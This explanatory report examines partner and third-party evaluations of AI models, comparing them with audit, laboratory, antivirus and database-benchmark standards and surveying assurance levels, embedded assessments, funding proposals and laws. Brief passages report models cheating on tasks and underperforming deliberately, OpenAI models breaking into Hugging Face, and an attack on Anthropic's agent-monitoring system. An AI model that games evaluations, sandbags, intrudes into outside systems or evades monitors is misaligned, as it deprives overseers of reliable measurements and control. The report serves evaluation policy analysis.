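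The TPC called the comparisons invalid. According to Chris Elford, who chaired the TPC's group for that benchmark, Nvidia had rewritten the database queries in another programming language. It had also reported only the time to run 30 queries in succession, omitting the benchmark's other two main parts, the time to load the data and the test in which several queries run at once.

Nvidia replied that it had needed the changes to run the benchmark on its graphics chips, that the improvements were real, and that it was working on an official submission. Elford worked at Intel, a competitor, so he also had a stake in the dispute. But he accepted that a company could measure one part for its own engineering, and told BigDATAwire that Nvidia's publication would have been fine if it had explained how its test differed.

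The TPC requires anyone who publishes results from a modified version of one of its benchmarks to include a standard sentence saying the results are "not comparable" to official ones. OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra, which mixed scores from two harnesses, could have used a similar warning.

Nvidia's case also shows the limits of enforcement. The TPC complained publicly in January 2021, long after the announcement had attracted most of its attention. The TPC's fines for a member's major violation range from $500 to $10,000, which is trivial for a large technology company, so embarrassment and possible expulsion probably matter more.

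### A partner evaluation beside the four standards

The last column below describes a typical launch-day report by a customer of the developer. Some firms do better on individual points.

| | Company audit (SEC) | Laboratory test (ISO/IEC 17025) | Antivirus test (AMTSO) | Database benchmark (TPC) | Partner evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the evaluator | A committee of the client's board | The customer | The tester or whoever commissions the test | The maker, from an approved list | The developer |
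| Who pays | The client | The customer, often the maker | Varies, but the report must disclose it | The maker | Often unstated |
| Other ties | Mostly banned | Allowed if the laboratory controls the risk | Allowed with disclosure | The auditor must be free of conflicts | Common, with partial disclosure |
| Method | Professional standards | Identified in the report, with any changes | In a plan sent out before the test | In the benchmark's rules | The evaluator's choice, sometimes made after seeing results |
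| What the result covers | The accounts for stated periods | Only the items tested | A stated product version | A system on sale within about six months | Often an unnamed checkpoint |
| Who checks the evaluator | The PCAOB | An accreditation body, if the laboratory is accredited | AMTSO, for procedure only | The TPC and rival companies | Nobody with a formal role |

All four fields are subject to commercial influence. The company under examination often pays, and in three of the fields it can have a say in who does the work. Accounting, product testing and software testing differ from partner evaluations mainly because they fix more of the method in advance and let someone other than the company and its examiner check it.

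### Closest to a customer's own test

Harvey, XBOW and Bolt.new all use the models they test, so their evaluations are closest to second-party testing. Companies routinely do this kind of testing, as when a carmaker tests a supplier's brakes before fitting them. No one expects the carmaker to be neutral, but it has a strong reason to get the answer right because it bears the consequences of any mistake.

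That reason is weaker when the tester publishes the result for others. If XBOW overrates a model on its own benchmark, it can choose a different one for its product, but a reader who relied on the report may have bought the wrong model. When XBOW reports that a model needs a harness like XBOW's, it is closer to a first party describing its own goods.

It is unfair to criticise these firms for failing to perform an audit they never promised. The label "Independent benchmarking" for XBOW's Mythos findings, for instance, came from SecurityWeek. A fairer criticism is often that people read a customer's test as an audit. Evaluators and developers share the blame if they encourage that reading, for example by calling the tester a third party or by quoting a score without naming the customer who measured it.

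### Which duties would transfer

Partner evaluators could adopt several of these duties with almost no effort. AMTSO's disclosures would take a few sentences stating who paid, what the evaluator buys from or sells to the developer, and how it got access. Evaluators could name the checkpoint and add the laboratory's one-sentence warning that results apply only to the item tested. Whenever a firm changes its metric or harness, it could add another sentence giving the TPC's warning about comparisons.

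A test plan requires more thought, but a firm that runs the same benchmark on every new model could write it once and reuse it. Publishing the developer's comments beside the report would also take little effort. The developer would still need to see a draft to catch secrets and security flaws, but it could respond publicly to conclusions it disliked. Like the TPC, an evaluator could spend extra time on unexpectedly good scores, although its report might then miss launch day.

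Applying the SEC's ban on business ties to AI evaluations would have much greater drawbacks because it would exclude most partner evaluators. Readers would lose tests on real legal work and private code, which few neutral organisations can run. The ban makes more sense for firms that call themselves auditors. Rotation would also have significant drawbacks, since it needs a supply of qualified replacements, and a tester who knows how the last three models failed is hard to replace.

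Full disclosure on the TPC's scale would expose client data and trade secrets, and could take months to prepare. Even then, rivals couldn't repeat a test until the model was public. AI evaluation also lacks an established body to certify testers or settle disputes. Kalkar and colleagues describe the field's standards-setters and accreditors as only just emerging. These bodies would also need funding that doesn't give developers control over them.

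AMTSO's freedom to test a product whose maker objects is the principle that applies least well to unreleased AI models. An evaluator can't buy a model before its release, so the developer can prevent a test by refusing access. Once the model is on sale, anyone can repeat a partner's test on the public version if the partner has published enough of its method and the developer's terms allow it.

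## Proposals and rules for third-party assessment of AI

In 2025 and 2026, researchers, evaluators and lawmakers made many proposals to weaken developers' control over early testing. Most concern catastrophic risks, such as an AI system helping someone build a biological weapon, and barely cover testing by customers like Harvey or XBOW. But developers control safety laboratories' access to unreleased models in much the same way as customers' access, so several of the proposals would also improve partner evaluations.

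### Four levels of assurance

Two outside assessments can reach the same conclusion after very different amounts of checking. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels. An auditor would state the level next to the conclusion so that readers know which errors the audit could have missed.

| Level | Duration | What auditors can see | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
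|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an API, its reasoning, some internal documents | Deliberate concealment; gaps between the company's documents and its practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals, samples of training and test logs, staff in several departments | Secret training runs; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
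| 3, high | Several years | All models, the training data, any process or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampered monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Tricks that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Auditors take less on trust at each successive level. At level 1, they run their own tests but accept most of what the company tells them about the model and its safeguards. At level 2, they repeat a sample of the company's tests and use statistical patterns in the model's output to confirm that they audited the version users get. At level 3, they can examine anything, and someone other than the company must fund the audit. Level 4 audits should hold up even if the company is determined to cheat, and Brundage and colleagues compare them with the verification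 of arms-control treaties. In January 2026, they thought level 3 was very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible.

Brundage and colleagues call level 1 the peak of current practice because even the best outside assessments at the end of 2025 relied heavily on the company's own statements. Most evaluators had the same access as the public. The few with early access usually sent prompts through an API and read the answers, and they rarely tested the model again after the developer changed it. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by its models among the first assessments to reach level 1. METR has had deeper access since then, so their description is already a little out of date.

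Judging by what firms publish, most partner evaluations would fall below level 1. XBOW's report on Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, gives results for an unnamed checkpoint. For many readers this matters less than it sounds, because a law firm choosing a model doesn't need to know whether Anthropic has hidden a training run. But the law firm would benefit from a level 2 audit, since Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at that level to catch a company that selects its most favourable test results. Readers of a launch page can't detect such selection themselves.

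Partner evaluators could adopt another part of the proposal without an auditor. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to be published with the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse when those assumptions stop being true. XBOW could have written that its cost ranking held only at the price it assumed for Mythos Preview. Readers would then have known to stop using the ranking when the cheaper Mythos 5 came out.

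### Evaluators inside the company

Tests through an API can't show what a developer does with its models internally. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which auditors correctly find that a company's best-known product is safe but miss a riskier model elsewhere in the company. In an embedded assessment, evaluators usually work in the developer's offices with roughly the access of an employee. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two such assessments.

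In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about. That summer, staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face. Even though they were on site, they couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to analyze that they had to leave much of the work to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

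Charnock and colleagues want such assessments to run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. Evaluators would get any information they asked for unless the company gave them a specific reason for refusing. The company could cut sensitive details from a report, but the evaluators would tell readers whether the cuts affected the conclusions. The company would then have to publish a plan stating which recommendations it would follow. Serious problems it left unresolved would go to its board, and eventually to a government body.

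Developers have reasons to hesitate, since evaluators working on site will see trade secrets by accident and may find something that gets the company into legal trouble. Kalkar and colleagues worry instead that developers will set the terms and the questions. They cite research by the Center for Democracy & Technology on how often evaluators and company staff share social circles and ideas about the risks of AI. Sharing an office would probably make this overlap worse. Charnock and colleagues point out that banks, nuclear plants and meat producers already have inspectors on site. But those inspectors generally answer to a government, and the company can't replace them.

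A customer such as XBOW would be a poor choice of embedded evaluator, because it could use what it learned inside OpenAI to improve its own product. But embedded evaluators could check facts about partner evaluations that outsiders cannot, such as which checkpoint each partner tested and how many critical comments the developer left off its launch page. Charnock and colleagues focus on the risks of AI that developers use internally, so these checks would be an extra task, but a small one, since the developer already has the records.

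### Who chooses and who pays

In an appendix on the risks of having audited companies pay for their own audits, Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of funding, including insurers, funds run by regulators, business users and an industry levy. They are most interested in regulators and insurers, because an insurer that misjudges a risk loses money. But they think there is too little evidence to recommend any of these options, and call for research instead.

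In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Each large developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. When they wrote, the top companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would have paid about $10 million to $50 million. At Brundage and colleagues' estimated costs, $10 million would buy 16 to 33 level 1 audits, or at most ten level 2 audits. A non-profit would run the fund, and assessors would have to stop assessing a company after a set period.

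The weakness of this plan is that companies would join voluntarily, so developers unhappy with the results could stop contributing. Koivula and Tlaie hope that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, will start the fund.

Kalkar and colleagues would make payment for independent verification organisations (IVOs) compulsory. IVOs are licensed bodies that check whether AI systems meet set requirements. Developers now choose and pay their own evaluators, which they compare with the credit-rating system before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if the first didn't give them the top rating.

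Under their scheme, one public or non-profit body would license IVOs, and a separately governed administrator would collect fees from developers. To win a job, an IVO would submit an evaluation plan, which would double as a form of preregistration. The administrator would choose among the qualified bidders by rotation or competition. The developer could object that an IVO had a conflict of interest or lacked the skills, but couldn't name a replacement. Payment would depend on finishing agreed stages of the work. An IVO would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures, so it would have no financial reason to be lenient or harsh.

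Two provisions would close loopholes that earlier evaluators have encountered. An IVO could report "too little evidence to reach a conclusion" as a valid finding, so a developer couldn't pass by withholding information. The fund would set money aside for repeat tests, which neither the developer nor the original evaluator could veto.

Kalkar and colleagues use Meta's Oversight Board to show why they want a legal duty to pay. The board hears appeals against Meta's decisions about users' posts. Meta put $130 million into a trust for the board's first six years and couldn't take the money back, but the board still depends on Meta to top up the trust. All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, which has an interest in more third-party assessment. They acknowledge that most of the institutions in their scheme don't exist yet.

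Paying evaluators from a pooled fund would do little for the independence of a firm like XBOW, whose best-documented ties to developers aren't fees. It would help more if a neutral administrator gave out some of the early-access places, because a firm with a record of harsh reports would then have the same chance of getting one as a friendly firm. The fund could also pay a neutral laboratory to repeat a partner's main test once the model was on sale. Running the models may be cheap, as it was for Stenstrom and two colleagues, though staff time would add to the cost.

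### What an evaluator has to control

Rotation requires enough qualified evaluators. Brundage and colleagues estimate that probably a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation. Many more people could design a good test but may lack the means to run it.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes design authority from infrastructure authority. An evaluator has design authority if it decides what to test and how, and infrastructure authority if it controls the computers, data, money and model access that the test requires. The paper covers twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and three joint tests by the international network of government AI institutes. In one joint test, Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Swahili. The institutes that led the exercises ran the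 models, and nothing in the published record shows Kenya's institute doing so.

In these cases, evaluators with authority over an evaluation's design but not its infrastructure were never more than partially independent. This follows partly from how Adan and colleagues define independence, which includes being able to keep testing new models and to criticise them without risking access. An evaluator that depends on someone else's infrastructure will nearly always fail that test. The definition is still useful because it treats not being invited back as a loss of independence, even if nobody interfered with the last report.

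XBOW has design authority because it chooses its own tasks, harness and scoring rule, but the developer controls the model before release. Adan and colleagues call this combination "dependent innovation". They treat a charitable grant as the evaluator's own resource, but would say that a developer's free credits give the evaluator only partial control, because the developer can withdraw them. METR has both kinds of support, since donations fund its work and developers provide access and tokens.

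After the launch, XBOW can buy as many tokens as it needs, which many universities couldn't afford. If it repeated its early test on the released model and published both scores, it would depend much less on the developer for that result.

### Developers' guidance and evaluators' guidance

The Frontier Model Forum published its report on third-party assessment in August 2025. The Forum gives three reasons to bring in outsiders: to check the developer's own tests, to test the model by different methods, and to supply expertise the developer lacks. It says assessors should have independent judgement but receive "only the minimum information necessary". In open-ended tests, the assessors can be the developer's own employees if they are independent enough of the team that ran the original assessment, though this would be first-party testing in the older terminology.

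OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives much more detail about the test itself. It says evaluators should decide which kind of claim they want to support before they choose a harness. To show what a model can do at its best, they should use the strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user would have. To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and use the same harness or a set of harnesses chosen in advance. To test safeguards, they should attack as hard as a realistic adversary would.

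Evaluators should also report how they checked for problems that could distort the score, including refusals, broken tasks, leaked answers, cheating and deliberate underperformance. OpenAI gives METR's test of GPT-5.4 as an example. At first, the model appeared able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After METR read the results and stopped counting successes that came from cheating, the figure fell to about 6 hours.

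For tests with repeated attempts, OpenAI recommends considering the expected cost of a success, which is

cost per attempt / success rate,

if the attempts are independent and cost about the same. A model that costs $10 per attempt and succeeds 5% of the time costs $200 per success. A second model that costs $60 and succeeds 40% of the time costs $150. XBOW's readers could have used such a figure, which combines the two things that a security team wants to know.

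The playbook also says that anyone who compares systems in different optimised set-ups should say so. Three months later, OpenAI mixed scores from two harnesses in its launch table for GPT-6 Astra without labelling the comparison. The playbook addresses outside evaluators, but readers need the same warning from developers.

OpenAI also asks evaluators who test its models' abilities to run at least one baseline in Codex, its own programming tool. That is reasonable, since many customers use the models that way. OpenAI's suggestion to use Codex as a common harness for comparing different companies' models is more questionable. The software is open source, so rivals can inspect it, but OpenAI has more reason to make it work well with its own models than with Claude.

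Evaluators have their own standard, AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum. METR, Transluce, SecureBio and five other organisations founded the forum in December 2025. SecureBio's published account of how it applies the standard makes the differences from the industry's guidance fairly clear.

| Question | Frontier Model Forum | OpenAI's playbook | AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may pay? | No rule | No rule | Developers may cover costs, but SecureBio discloses this and payment can't depend on the results |
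| Who decides the method? | The developer or the assessor, depending on the purpose | The evaluator, with guidance from OpenAI and a Codex baseline | The evaluator |
| How much access? | The minimum necessary | Reasoning and other records where the test needs them | A version close to release, and a request for one without safeguards |
| Who controls publication? | No rule | No rule | The evaluator, with cuts only for confidential or dangerous material |

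The two sides agree on much of how to run and report a test, but they disagree on independence and publication. The Frontier Model Forum and OpenAI leave those subjects to private contracts, in which the developer is usually the stronger party. SecureBio does not let developers remove a finding because it is unfavourable, and it publishes its own report when it thinks transparency requires it. But AEF-1 is voluntary, and a developer that dislikes its terms can look for an evaluator that hasn't adopted it.

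A commercial partner could follow most of SecureBio's practices without giving up its business. One is to keep some test tasks entirely private. If a model does much better on the other tasks than on the private ones, the answers to the other tasks may have leaked. Another is to give developers only summary scores, so they can't train a model to fix its failures on particular tasks.

Keeping tasks private is harder when the model runs on the developer's servers. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot that may offer a solution. Three Google DeepMind researchers wrote that in the pilot, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". If such a system were widely available, XBOW could test an unreleased model without revealing its applications to a company that might train on them.

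### What the law requires now

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes furthest on outside testing before a release. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign and comply are presumed to meet the related duties in the EU's AI Act. Signatories must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in Charnock et al.), with exceptions such as when a company can't find a qualified evaluator. Meta and the Chinese developers hadn't signed when Brundage and colleagues wrote their paper.

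Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but they don't have to use any. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Brundage and colleagues note that neither law covers social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

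Other states have gone further or taken a different route. Kalkar and colleagues list these measures, among others.

| State law | Date enacted | Effect on outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut HB 5222 | May 2026 | Starts a pilot with up to five approved IVOs; companies that pass get some help with evidence in civil cases |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | Requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028 |
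| California SB 813 | September 2026 | Lets organisations apply for official IVO status; developers needn't use one |
| California AB 1405 | September 2026 | Requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029 |

Illinois has made the biggest change, because its developers can't opt out of audits. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of the companies they audit. But each company still hires its own auditor, which is the arrangement Kalkar and colleagues most want to end. AVERI, the institute that Brundage leads, endorsed the bill, according to MINT Research.

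These laws barely cover partner evaluations, because they deal with safety and mostly with catastrophic risk, which tests of legal work such as BigLaw Bench don't measure. The guidance has the same limit. The Frontier Model Forum's report excludes general performance tests, and Brundage and colleagues say that customers' tests of products they might adopt are important but not their focus.

Hacking is the main exception, since XBOW's benchmark measures an ability that is useful to customers but dangerous if misused. If OpenAI presented XBOW's results as an external evaluation under the EU's code, someone would have to decide whether a company that builds its product on OpenAI's models is independent.

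Kalkar and colleagues want the law to cover ordinary uses as well. They would judge each use separately, so a model might need an IVO's evaluation for screening job applicants but not for drafting emails. An IVO would examine Harvey's legal product as law firms use it, so Harvey, now an evaluator, would itself be evaluated.

### Proposals in Congress

The US has no federal law of this kind. In June 2026 a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act proposed that federally licensed IVOs assess frontier models every six months. It would have overridden some state laws and protected IVOs from lawsuits except those over wilful misconduct. The FRONTIER AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in July, also called for licensed IVOs to carry out assessments every six months.

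*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) reports that by early December the debate had moved on to three proposals: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. This would answer the complaint that embedded evaluators depend on the company's goodwill.

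In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he proposed requiring all frontier developers to accept them, along with outside testing. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This wait would apply to a developer's own research, so it wouldn't necessarily give Harvey or XBOW more time to test a model before its release.

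David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company is shaping the rules to suit itself. The cost of audits partly supports this criticism. A level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, which is 6% to 12% of the budget of a start-up that spends $5 million a year, but about 0.01% for a company that spends $5 billion. Brundage and colleagues accept that some small companies might not launch a product if they had to pay for an audit.

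Lawmakers can exempt small companies, as Illinois does by covering only large frontier developers. Large firms could still gain an advantage among evaluators, because a consulting company such as Accenture can afford secure offices and a compliance department more easily than a laboratory with twenty staff. Kalkar and colleagues suggest scaling some requirements to the evaluator's size, so that a small IVO could qualify with written procedures and declarations of interest.

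### Rules on endorsements

Advertising law comes closer to covering partner evaluations than any of the AI laws, because it applies to ordinary claims about how well a product works. The *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising*, last revised in 2023, explain how the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applies the ban on deceptive advertising to endorsements. An endorsement is a promotional message that readers are likely to take as the opinion of someone other than the advertiser. If the endorser has a tie to the advertiser that readers wouldn't expect and that could affect how much weight they give the message, the message should disclose the tie clearly. The guides' examples include free products and early access to a product.

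One of the FTC's examples closely resembles a partner evaluation. A drug company pays a large share of the cost of a study that an outside research organisation designs and runs. If the company cites the findings in its advertising, it should disclose the payment, even though it did not control the method.

The customers' remarks on Anthropic's launch pages fit the definition of an endorsement well. Anthropic already discloses that the customers were early-access testers. It would probably also have to disclose any free credits or payments large enough to matter to readers. The FTC's endorsement guides less clearly cover a partner's own blog post, because its main purpose may be to promote the partner's product. But the FTC applies the guides to people who praise a product on their own sites after getting it free, so a company like XBOW would be wise to assume that they apply.

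The guides also limit how advertisers can use their best results. The FTC expects readers to assume they will generally get the same results as a customer quoted in an ad. An advertiser without evidence that those results are typical should state what users usually get. On a strict reading, Bolt.new would need to state the usual gain alongside its "up to 10%".

A separate FTC rule from 2024 bans businesses from presenting a review site they control as independent. The rule is unlikely to affect Artificial Analysis or Arena, since developers don't own or run them. Buying a ranking company's services or sharing data with it doesn't amount to controlling it.

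Endorsement law does little about weak methods. Advertisers need evidence for their claims, but the FTC's endorsement guides don't require a security firm to publish its task count, confidence interval or the model checkpoint it tested. The guides apply to promotion, so they don't cover a news site that mistakenly calls a partner's test independent. They are also the FTC's interpretation of the law, so to act against a company, the FTC would have to show that the message was likely to mislead reasonable readers about something that mattered to them. That could be difficult if the readers were corporate security teams, who may already expect a firm with early access to have a relationship with the developer.
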